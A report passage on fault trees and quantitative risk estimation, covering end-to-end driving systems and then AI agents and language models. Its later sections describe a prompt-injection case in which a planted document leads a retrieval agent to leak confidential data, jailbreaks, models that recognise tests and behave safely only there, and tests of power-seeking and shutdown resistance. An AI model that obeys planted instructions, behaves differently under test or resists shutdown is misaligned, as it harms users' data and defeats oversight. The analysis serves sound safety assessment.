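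The number of incidents is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. School districts, cameras and news coverage affect which bus violations become known. Even for crashes, researchers had to read hundreds of written descriptions to decide which crashes a person would have reported to the police, and *Rise of the machines* calls that method unsustainable as fleets grow.

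Companies also write the technical explanations in their own recall reports. Waymo left the standard form's field for the cause of the defect blank in its flood, school-bus and construction-zone filings, although other fields contain partial explanations. No manufacturer appears to have published a quantified fault tree for a deployed automated car. The record can show that a fault tree covering only missed objects would have left out serious failures, but not whether any company relied on such a tree or whether its probabilities were correct.

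## Driving systems with no separate perception component

All the fault trees described so far are for cars in which one component detects pedestrians and another plans the car's path. Some newer systems replace both with a single neural network that turns sensor data directly into a path. This network can still steer the car into a pedestrian, but it may never produce a list of road users that the pedestrian could be missing from.

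Engineers call driving systems with no separate perception component end-to-end. In the simplest form, developers give the network sensor recordings together with the paths that human drivers took, and training adjusts the whole network until its own paths come close to theirs, without anyone having to label the pedestrians. captaincaptain's *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, a set of notes on a talk by Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, describes an input of about 2 billion tokens (small pieces of data), mostly from 30 seconds of video from seven cameras. The output is two tokens, the next steering and acceleration commands.

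### Three kinds of design

Some early networks produced only a path. According to *GraphAD* (2024), researchers later put tasks such as detection back into the network to make it more transparent. The best-known example is UniAD (2023), which has modules for perception, prediction and planning but trains them together. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that these modules exchange learned sets of numbers called "task queries", and that the planner uses what the earlier modules extracted. Para-Drive instead runs perception and planning at the same time, according to *HiP-AD* (2025).

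A third design adds a separate checker, which can reject the learned driver's path before the car follows it.

Tesla and Wayve, a British company that supplies carmakers, describe their systems as a single network. Elluswamy says Tesla trains everything from the sensor inputs to the controls together, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Tesla has built tools for interpreting the network, including one that reconstructs the scene in 3D. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says adding a rules-based system often gives the worst of both worlds. But Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that Wayve's software also produces a "safety map" of the traffic and identifies safe paths. The map is a checker if it can veto a path, but the description does not make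 clear whether it can.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model whose parts exchange learned numbers and can be trained end to end. The model also outputs explicit objects and road layouts, and a separate layer in the car verifies each path. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

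Nvidia runs two systems side by side, which it describes as a safety-certified perception and planning stack and an end-to-end stack with its Alpamayo model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Alpamayo is trained "literally from camera in to actuation out", according to EVMagz.

Mobileye has kept a modular design, with separate models for sensing, planning and acting (*Compound AI*, 2025). Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, say in an undated slide deck, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, that their network can also output control commands directly. They say they use this output only as a redundant component with modest reliability.

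All five companies were describing products they sell, and none of these descriptions is detailed enough for an outsider to draw a fault tree.

### Where the missed pedestrian goes

In a modular car, the planner receives a list of objects and reacts to the list, whatever the camera image looked like. Engineers can therefore test the detector on images and the planner on lists, then combine the results:

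P(dangerous path) = P(missed) × P(dangerous path if missed) + P(reported) × P(dangerous path if reported)

They can measure the last factor without a camera by giving the planner thousands of invented lists.

The formula also holds for an end-to-end network with a detection output, but engineers can no longer measure its parts separately. The network doesn't take a list as input, so they have to run the whole system on sensor data and count the outcomes. In this invented example, they test a million encounters with a pedestrian.

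| | Safe path | Dangerous path |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian reported | 999,880 | 20 |
| Pedestrian not reported | 95 | 5 |

The detection output has a misdetection rate of 10⁻⁴, and the car chooses a dangerous path in 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Neither figure determines the other. If the network chose a dangerous path in 2,000 encounters in which it reported the pedestrian, the misdetection rate would still be 10⁻⁴. Developers could also improve the detection output until it missed no pedestrians without removing any of the dangerous paths.

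Both kinds of mismatch are plausible. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz point out that a network trained to imitate people tends to reproduce common mistakes rather than rare correct behaviour. Most drivers roll through stop signs, so the network may recognise the sign and roll through as well. Conversely, a network might fail to report a pedestrian but still brake because the car ahead is braking.

Dickmann (2025), in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, describes a test ride in which a family stepped onto a zebra crossing and Wayve's car slowed before the crossing was fully visible, matching the car ahead. A passenger can't tell whether the network responded to the family or to the other car. If it responded to the other car, it might not brake for pedestrians when there is no car ahead.

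When a driving system has no separate perception component, a basic event called "pedestrian missed" has no natural place in the fault tree. Kendall considers it naive to expect to trace the behaviour of a complex intelligent machine to a single cause. If he is right, engineers will find it hard to break the driving system down into basic events.

### The argument about data

The loss also affects how much testing a company needs. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argued in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that using modules greatly reduces the amount of data needed. As with the tests without a miss described earlier, showing that a whole system fails with a probability of at most ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples, and an end-to-end system can't avoid this test.

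For a modular system, they write a failure as several events that must coincide, such as a camera miss, a radar miss and a vehicle in a dangerous position. If earlier events in the list make each event at most c times as likely, then for T events

P(failure) ≤ cᵀ × P(first event) × … × P(last event)

With three events of probability 10⁻⁶ and c = 1.1, the upper limit on the failure probability is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The events can be common enough to test even when the failure is too rare. If none of the three events occurs in a million examples, the formula gives an upper limit of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ with 95% confidence. Counting failures of the whole system in the same examples gives an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶.

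This large reduction depends on three assumptions, one of which is the value of c. If c = 1.1 and two channels each miss one object in a million, the correlation between their misses can be only 10⁻⁷. Gottschalk and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.25 between networks with different views, which would make c about 250,000 for these channels, although their networks made far more errors than one in a million.

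Another assumption is that vehicles in dangerous positions are no harder to detect than vehicles in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reason that such vehicles are close, and that rare types are more likely to be at the side of the road than directly ahead. This reasoning is sensible for ordinary traffic, but a lorry lying across the lane is both unusual and in a dangerous position.

The most doubtful assumption concerns failures that occur even though every module works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give these failures a separate term, with a tyre explosion as an example, and assume that their probability is close to zero. But the Waymo car's failure to stop after it detected floodwater might belong in this term too, unless its designers had defined a module for floods. Measuring the term requires testing the whole car, again with about 1/ε examples. Engineers can therefore avoid the large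 test for a modular car only if they accept, without testing it, that their list of modules covers everything that matters.

Later theoretical work has complicated the related claim that end-to-end training can require exponentially more examples, but this work concerns models that produce an answer by repeating one learned step, which is quite different from driving. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case in which learning the final answer requires no examples, although learning the single step requires many. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) reports that the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to the number of steps if the training data contain only final answers, and doesn't grow if they contain every step.

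According to *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026), training on final answers alone needs at most about 40M/ε times as many examples as training on every step with a stricter error limit, where M is the number of steps. With ten steps and ε = 10⁻⁶, that factor is 400 million. Because this is an upper bound, the real difference may be much smaller, but the bound doesn't rule out a very large one. None of these results changes the number of examples needed to validate a finished system.

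Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz have since added an argument about sensors. Suppose a lidar, a radar and a camera each fail independently with probability ε, and the camera data are much harder to learn from. If developers train a separate network for each sensor and take a majority vote, the error falls to the order of ε². If they train one network on all three, the lidar and radar already give the right answer in all but about 2ε of the examples, so the network has few examples in which using the camera would reduce its error. In their model, the error stays at ε for a time of about T/ε, where T is the time needed to learn the camera task alone. With ε = 10⁻³, that is a thousand times T. The model is deliberately simple and doesn't show how a commercial network behaves, but it is a good reason not to draw a network with three sensor inputs as a two-out-of-three gate.

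### What measured comparisons show

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) compares a system called UAD with UniAD. UAD's planned paths led to a collision within three seconds in 0.43% of cases, compared with 0.71% for UniAD's. This suggests that a network can plan well without UniAD's elaborate modules. But both systems are end-to-end, so the comparison doesn't include a system with a separate perception component, and the test used recorded traffic that doesn't react to the car. One can also learn little from collision rates this high about failures that occur once in a million encounters.

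Thirumalai's statement that pure end-to-end systems fell short implies that Waymo has compared designs internally, but he gave no figures. Comparing fleets' crash rates can't show which design is safer either, because Waymo's and Tesla's cars also differ in sensors, maps and human supervision. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that he wouldn't call either technology safer than the other.

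### The case against a clean perception box

Supporters of end-to-end driving argue that dividing the system into components causes failures. In a post quoted by the blogger qwagrox, Elluswamy calls the interface between perception, prediction and planning "ill-defined". One of his examples is a car that must either drive through a large puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. A list of objects may not include the information the planner needs to choose, such as how deep the puddle looks or how far ahead the road is visible.

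The interface between perception and planning can also discard a warning. Suppose a detector is 40% confident that it has found a pedestrian half hidden behind a van, and the software drops every detection below 50%. The planner receives no record of the pedestrian and keeps its speed, while an end-to-end network could slow down slightly in response to the uncertain detection. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history whenever her classification changed. A fault tree with one box for "pedestrian missed" and another for "planner fails" could easily omit such a failure, because it arises between the two.

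This is a strong objection to trusting the total at the top of a modular tree, but it doesn't make an end-to-end system easier to assess. Elluswamy himself said that Tesla used to work with explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that joint training can reduce mismatches between modules but make failures harder to debug.

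### The whole driver as one basic event

An analyst can treat the driving software as a single unit and give it one basic event per scenario, such as "the car chooses a dangerous path when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van". Hardware faults keep their own branches. The team then has to measure how often each scenario occurs and how often the whole car fails in it.

Suppose a scenario occurs e times per hour and is allowed to cause at most b dangerous failures per hour. The car may then fail in at most b/e of the encounters, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3e/b encounters without a failure. Collecting that many encounters in ordinary traffic takes about 3/b hours, however common the scenario is. If b is 10 FIT, this equals the 300 million hours calculated earlier.

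Staged tests help with rare scenarios. The team needs only 30,000 staged encounters for a scenario that occurs once in 10,000 hours, but 3 billion for one that occurs ten times an hour.

This approach replaces the assumption of separability with the assumptions that the list of scenarios is complete and that the test encounters within each scenario resemble those on the road. University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes a framework that Wayve and the university have developed for testing data sets against the operational design domain. Such a framework could reveal missing conditions, but it can't supply the failure rates.

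### Intermediate outputs as evidence

Engineers can also use any information about the scene that the network outputs. Alpamayo, for example, outputs a reason for its next action. Such outputs may help Nissan, which plans to sell cars with Wayve's system. Nissan's technology chief finds it hard to see how that system makes decisions.

To use an output in a fault tree, the team needs joint counts like those in the invented table, which require tests of the complete system. It also has to assume that the path depends on the output in the same way on the road as in the tests. Engineers can examine this dependence by intervening, for example by deleting the pedestrian from the numbers that UniAD's planner receives. If the path doesn't change, the planner was not relying on the deleted information. If the detection output is only a side branch, deleting it will never change the path, so its accuracy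 is weak evidence of how the car will behave.

*UniSTPA* (2025) uses STPA instead of a fault tree to analyze the network's internal layers and stages such as data preparation and training. STPA looks for unsafe control actions and interactions rather than failed parts. The resulting list of hazards can guide the design of monitors, but it doesn't include the probability of each hazard.

### A checker between the driver and the brakes

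With a checker, the tree regains a structure that doesn't depend on how the learned driver works inside. Mobileye's version has three parts. A primary system proposes a path, a guardian accepts or rejects it, and a fallback system takes over after a rejection. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state that if each part fails independently with a probability of at most ε, the combination fails with a probability on the order of ε². With invented numbers per encounter, the tree might look like this:

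- The car follows a dangerous path (OR gate)
  - The checker lets a dangerous path through (AND gate)
    - The learned driver proposes a dangerous path: 10⁻⁴
    - The checker accepts it: 10⁻²
  - The fallback fails (AND gate)
    - The checker rejects the driver's path, rightly or wrongly: 1.1 × 10⁻³
    - The fallback path is dangerous: 10⁻³

The total is 2.1 × 10⁻⁶. More than half of it comes from the fallback, which the car uses mostly after false alarms, so a stricter checker could make the car less safe.

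The checker needs the positions of pedestrians, so "pedestrian missed" returns to the tree as a cause of checker errors. If the checker relies on the learned driver's list of objects, one miss causes both to fail. If 40% of the driver's dangerous paths result from such shared misses, the checker accepts about 41% of dangerous paths instead of 1%, and the total rises twentyfold to about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

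It is unclear how far Waymo avoids this problem. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the checking layer independent and says it checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws, partly using AI. But according to the 2025 post, the driving model supplies objects and signals for validating paths. The layer may well have other sources of information, but neither post establishes that its perception errors are independent of the driving model's.

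The team also has to measure how often the checker accepts the dangerous paths that this particular driver proposes. To support the 1% figure with 95% confidence, it needs about 300 such paths, all rejected. If the driver proposes one in every 10,000 encounters, collecting them takes 3 million encounters, the same number as a direct test of the combined rate of 10⁻⁶. Feeding the checker artificial dangerous paths is much quicker, but then the team must assume that the checker rejects them no more reliably than it rejects the driver's real mistakes. A crude path through a clearly visible pedestrian is probably easier to reject than a path the driver chose because the pedestrian was hard to see.

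Wayve objects to checkers based on fixed rules. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic becomes "brittle" in situations that nobody predicted. This is a reason to measure false rejections in unusual scenes, where the fallback may also be weakest.

### Whole scenarios in simulation

Simulating a modular planner takes little compute because the planner needs only lists of objects as input. An end-to-end driver needs realistic camera images and, depending on the car, lidar and radar data. The simulated traffic must also react to the car. Waymo (2026) considers replayed recordings insufficient because the other vehicles in them ignore what the car does, so it uses closed-loop simulation, in which they respond.

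The team counts dangerous outcomes per simulated encounter and multiplies that rate by the scenario's exposure. This method replaces the separability assumption with the assumption that simulated sensor data cause the same mistakes as real data, at the same rate. The team can test this by recreating real encounters in the simulator. If the car braked late in 50 recorded encounters but in only 10 of their simulated copies, the simulated rate of late braking is too low, and running more simulations won't correct it.

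Waymo's driver, its simulator and the "Critic" that evaluates the driving all derive from the same foundation model, so an analyst building a fault tree shouldn't count the simulator and the Critic as independent checks on the driver. If the model represents people in wheelchairs poorly, the simulator might rarely generate them correctly, the driver might respond badly to them, and the Critic might not flag the error. Waymo also uses road data and human judgement, which could reveal the problem.

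## Applying the method to general-purpose AI

An end-to-end driving network has no separate detector, but it still does only one job. A large language model, a neural network that produces text in reply to text, can answer medical questions, write software and draft contracts. Developers also turn such models into agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use tools such as a web browser or an email account. Researchers have begun to draw risk trees for these systems. The trees resemble ordinary fault trees, but most of their numbers come from expert judgement.

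### Where published risk models get their probabilities

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt a method used in nuclear power and spaceflight. They doubt that a fault tree of components is enough, because engineers can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and an AI system may fail in ways the tree doesn't include. They still use fault trees to analyse individual harms.

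The probabilities come from assessors, who choose one of nine likelihood levels for a scenario. The highest covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers anything rarer than one in a trillion. Assessors can split a scenario into steps and multiply:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

The broad levels are meant to avoid false precision. But if the range for each of three steps spans a factor of ten, the lowest and highest possible products differ by a factor of 1,000. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team keeps the highest estimate to be cautious.

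In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, instead give point estimates with ranges. For cyberattacks, they calculate expected damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. If an AI model raised each factor by 30%, the expected damage would almost triple (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9). They break the probability of success into steps, much as in a fault tree, and place these in a Bayesian network with AND and OR gates.

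The values without AI come from statistics, past cases and an expert's review. To estimate the effect of AI, experts take a task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and assume it is the hardest one the model can solve. They then estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete each step.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom accepted and estimated the factors for one kind, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight, a language model playing five different experts estimated the factors, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

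In the ransomware case, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI raises the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. An earlier pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), also found large disagreements between experts.

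According to Murray and colleagues, some researchers assign a probability to each claim in a safety case and combine the results. This makes high confidence hard to reach, because ten independent claims at 99% each give only about 90% together. The method also assumes the claims are independent, which Murray and colleagues call problematic.

### A tree for one agent

The automotive method fits better when the system has a narrow task. Wisakanto and colleagues describe an agent that looks up documents in a database. An attacker adds a document with hidden instructions, the agent retrieves it while answering a routine question, and it then forwards confidential data to the attacker. With a permission check added and invented numbers per query, the tree might look like this:

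- The agent sends confidential data to an outsider (AND gate)
  - The agent retrieves a document with hidden instructions: 10⁻⁵
  - The model follows the instructions: 2 × 10⁻²
  - The permission check lets the message through: 10⁻²

The product is 2 × 10⁻⁹, which at a million queries a day means one leak every 500 days on average. Each element of the automotive practice has some counterpart here.

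| Automotive element | Counterpart for the agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter | A query or a complete task | Well, once someone has defined the failure |
| Operational design domain | The tools and data the agent may use | Developers can limit actions more easily than inputs |
| Triggering condition and its exposure | Retrieval of a planted document | Attackers influence the frequency |
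| Conditional error rate | Share of planted documents whose instructions the model follows | Testers can measure it if the model behaves the same in tests |
| Separate channels | A permission check in ordinary software | Well for such a check, less well for a second model |
| Field monitoring | Logs of queries and tool use | Well for counting queries, poorly for recording harm |

When an agent works in many steps, the encounter is usually better defined as the complete task than as a single step. If the agent makes an error in 1% of steps, and errors are independent, a task of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Many of those errors may be harmless or corrected later, as when a detector misses a few frames.

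Limiting the domain can also work. A company that blocks all email to outside addresses removes one route for the leak, just as a carmaker can exclude snow from the conditions in which its system operates. The agent's input is harder to limit because the documents it reads can contain any text.

### Many top events

A general-purpose model has no single top event because it serves so many tasks. Some of the harms also don't involve a wrong output. Wisakanto and colleagues separate hazards of incompetence, such as bad medical advice, from hazards of competence, such as good help with a cyberattack, where the model does exactly what the user asked. A missed pedestrian corresponds to a hazard of incompetence.

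The number of trees quickly becomes unmanageable. Murray and colleagues' cyber example has 560 combinations of attacker type, target type and method type, from which they select representative cases. They acknowledge that the selection favours attacks that have happened before.

Wisakanto and colleagues summarise many scenarios by reporting the highest risk level among them. This shows the worst risk level but not the total risk. If 20 independent scenarios of equal severity each have a probability of 10⁻³, the chance that at least one occurs is about 2%, twenty times the probability of any one of them. The automotive practice of dividing a risk budget among scenarios would require a total.

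### People who search for the triggering condition

An attacker can search for inputs that make a model fail, whereas a low sun doesn't become more common because a detector fails in it. If each wording of the hidden instructions has an independent 2% chance of working, an attacker who tries 100 wordings has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then use that wording everywhere.

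If the attacker finds a wording that works every time and plants enough of them that the agent retrieves a copy once every 1,000 queries, the first two probabilities in the tree rise to 10⁻³ and 1. The leak rate then rises to 10⁻⁵ per query, or ten leaks a day, which is 5,000 times the original rate even though the agent hasn't changed.

The tree still shows which barrier the company depends on. If the permission check is a fixed rule about recipients, new wording won't weaken it, although the attacker may look for a permitted recipient who can pass on the data. A cautious analyst would set the first two probabilities to 1 and ask whether the check is good enough on its own.

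Murray and colleagues address part of this problem by including the number of attackers and attempts as explicit factors that can grow as AI improves. But they don't model how those numbers depend on the probability of success, even though they expect more people to try an attack that is more likely to work.

### Tests that a model may recognise

Testers can estimate conditional error rates by creating faults on purpose. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), researchers made agents' tools malfunction. The agents treated the failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong.

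Those false alarms inflate the 58.8%. If the agents would have raised the same share of alarms regardless of the fault, they noticed only about 44% of the wrong values ((58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8)). An analyst estimating the error rate for a gate labelled "the tool returns a wrong value" should therefore use a figure closer to 56% than 41%. Repeated runs also matter, because two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

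Such rates apply to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as in testing. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that people who probe models for weaknesses are finding it harder to test those that can detect a test and adapt to it. A dummy on a test track can also differ from a real pedestrian, but a model that recognises tests could behave safely in the very cases used to calculate the rates.

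Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests as tests and never fails those. If it passes 10,000 tests, only about 1,000 of them are informative, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³. If the model recognises every test, the results give no upper limit. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this, because nobody knows in advance what fraction the model will recognise.

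### Forecasting rare outputs

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a query that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each test query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour. This gives more information than checking whether each answer is safe, because elicitation probabilities differ between queries even when every answer in a test is safe.

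The method forecasts how high this probability will be for the most dangerous queries in a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, which analysts also use for rare rainstorms, suggests that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Jones and colleagues estimate the constants C and k from the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, then extend the curve to larger n.

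The researchers tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. To save computation, the researchers mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which doesn't require sampling many answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

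Of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities. The comparison suggests that ordinary queries are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

Defining failure as producing one specific sentence is narrow, since a model can phrase the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query and looked for a keyword anywhere in each answer. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

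They also tested whether instructions that assign a model a role, such as health assistant, could lead it to choose power-seeking actions or resist being shut down. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but the model answered only multiple-choice questions, and its answers may not predict what an agent would do.

### Ten thousand queries without a failure

Suppose a company tests a model on 10,000 queries drawn at random from normal use and finds no harmful answers. The 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful answers is then 3 × 10⁻⁴ per query. At a million queries a day, that limit corresponds to 300 harmful answers a day.

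The company would need 3 million queries without a failure to support a limit of one failure a day. A car could take a year or more to collect that many encounters, but this model receives that many queries in three days. The difficulty is judging 3 million answers correctly. A limit of one failure a year would require about 1.1 billion queries without a failure, or three years of traffic.

Elicitation probabilities could give a more informative estimate from the same 10,000 queries. In this invented example, the fitted curve gives the following values.

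| One query in | Has an elicitation probability above |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 million | 2 × 10⁻² |

The first two rows come from the test, and the other two come from extending the curve. Adding up the elicitation probabilities of a million such queries gives about 0.13 harmful answers a day, or about one a week. That is more than 2,000 times lower than the limit from the clean test. The method gains information from near misses, much as BMW's engineers learned more from detection distances than from counting missed vehicles.

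The weekly figure is an extrapolation, not an upper limit. When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 queries to forecast the probability of at least one harmful answer in a larger set, their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20. With an error of that size, the true rate here could be anywhere from almost three harmful answers a day to one every five months. Their largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries, which is half a day's traffic in this example.

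Both calculations also assume that future queries resemble the test queries. Suppose ten of the million daily queries use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals, and half of them succeed. A random test of 10,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no jailbreak queries. If the jailbreak spreads online and people use it 1,000 times a day, it produces 500 harmful answers a day, more than the supposed upper limit of 300. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt their queries to the model.

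### Second opinions and field data

Developers often have one agent check another's work, which looks like an AND gate. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined where errors entered long tasks and what happened next. In 72% of failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs (about 63% of all failed runs) no agent acted on it.

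The 88% is a share of failed runs only, so it excludes runs in which an agent caught the error and the task succeeded. It therefore doesn't measure the probability that a checker misses an error. Crash reports have the same limitation when they omit crashes that drivers prevented. The result is still a reason not to multiply two agents' error rates as if they were independent, particularly if both use the same model. A rule in ordinary software that blocks payments above a fixed amount is a more convincing example of an independent check.

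Once a model is in use, its provider can count queries, which gives it the denominator for a failure rate that the public record of robotaxi incidents lacks. Failures are harder to count, because a plausible wrong answer may go unnoticed and a user who receives dangerous instructions may act on them months later somewhere else.

Public reports of agents' failures also lack the denominator. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) classifies 1,196 failure episodes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems. This collection can suggest branches for a fault tree, but not their probabilities. Murray and colleagues consider reports of AI incidents too scarce for robust quantitative analysis and add that old incidents may be a poor guide to new models.

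### Useful discipline or false precision

Murray and colleagues argue that even rough numbers are useful because other people can prove them wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't rise, someone has to revise the model, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute. Putting a number on each step also shows where experts disagree and which data are missing.

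To test whether experts engage with the numbers, the researchers gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, having falsified three of them along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three falsified probabilities. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were accurate.

The same research gives reason to doubt the numbers. In two of the nine cyber models, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the experts' uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those for attacks without AI and so lowered the average. The shape of these ranges therefore helped determine whether AI seemed to raise or lower the risk.

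The models also assign zero probability to routes that nobody listed. Engineers can include a "leak" term for such routes, similar to the basic event "unknown triggering condition" in a car's fault tree. Murray and colleagues left it out for simplicity but acknowledge that it matters. They also warn that their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme losses.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. That is sensible, and it applies to rankings as well as totals if the shape of a range can reverse a result. But it is a weaker objection to a fault tree for a narrow agent, such as the document agent, because the company that runs it could measure how often the model follows planted instructions and how often the permission check fails. The company would still have to guess how often attackers will plant documents, but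 it could show that guess separately instead of hiding it in the total.
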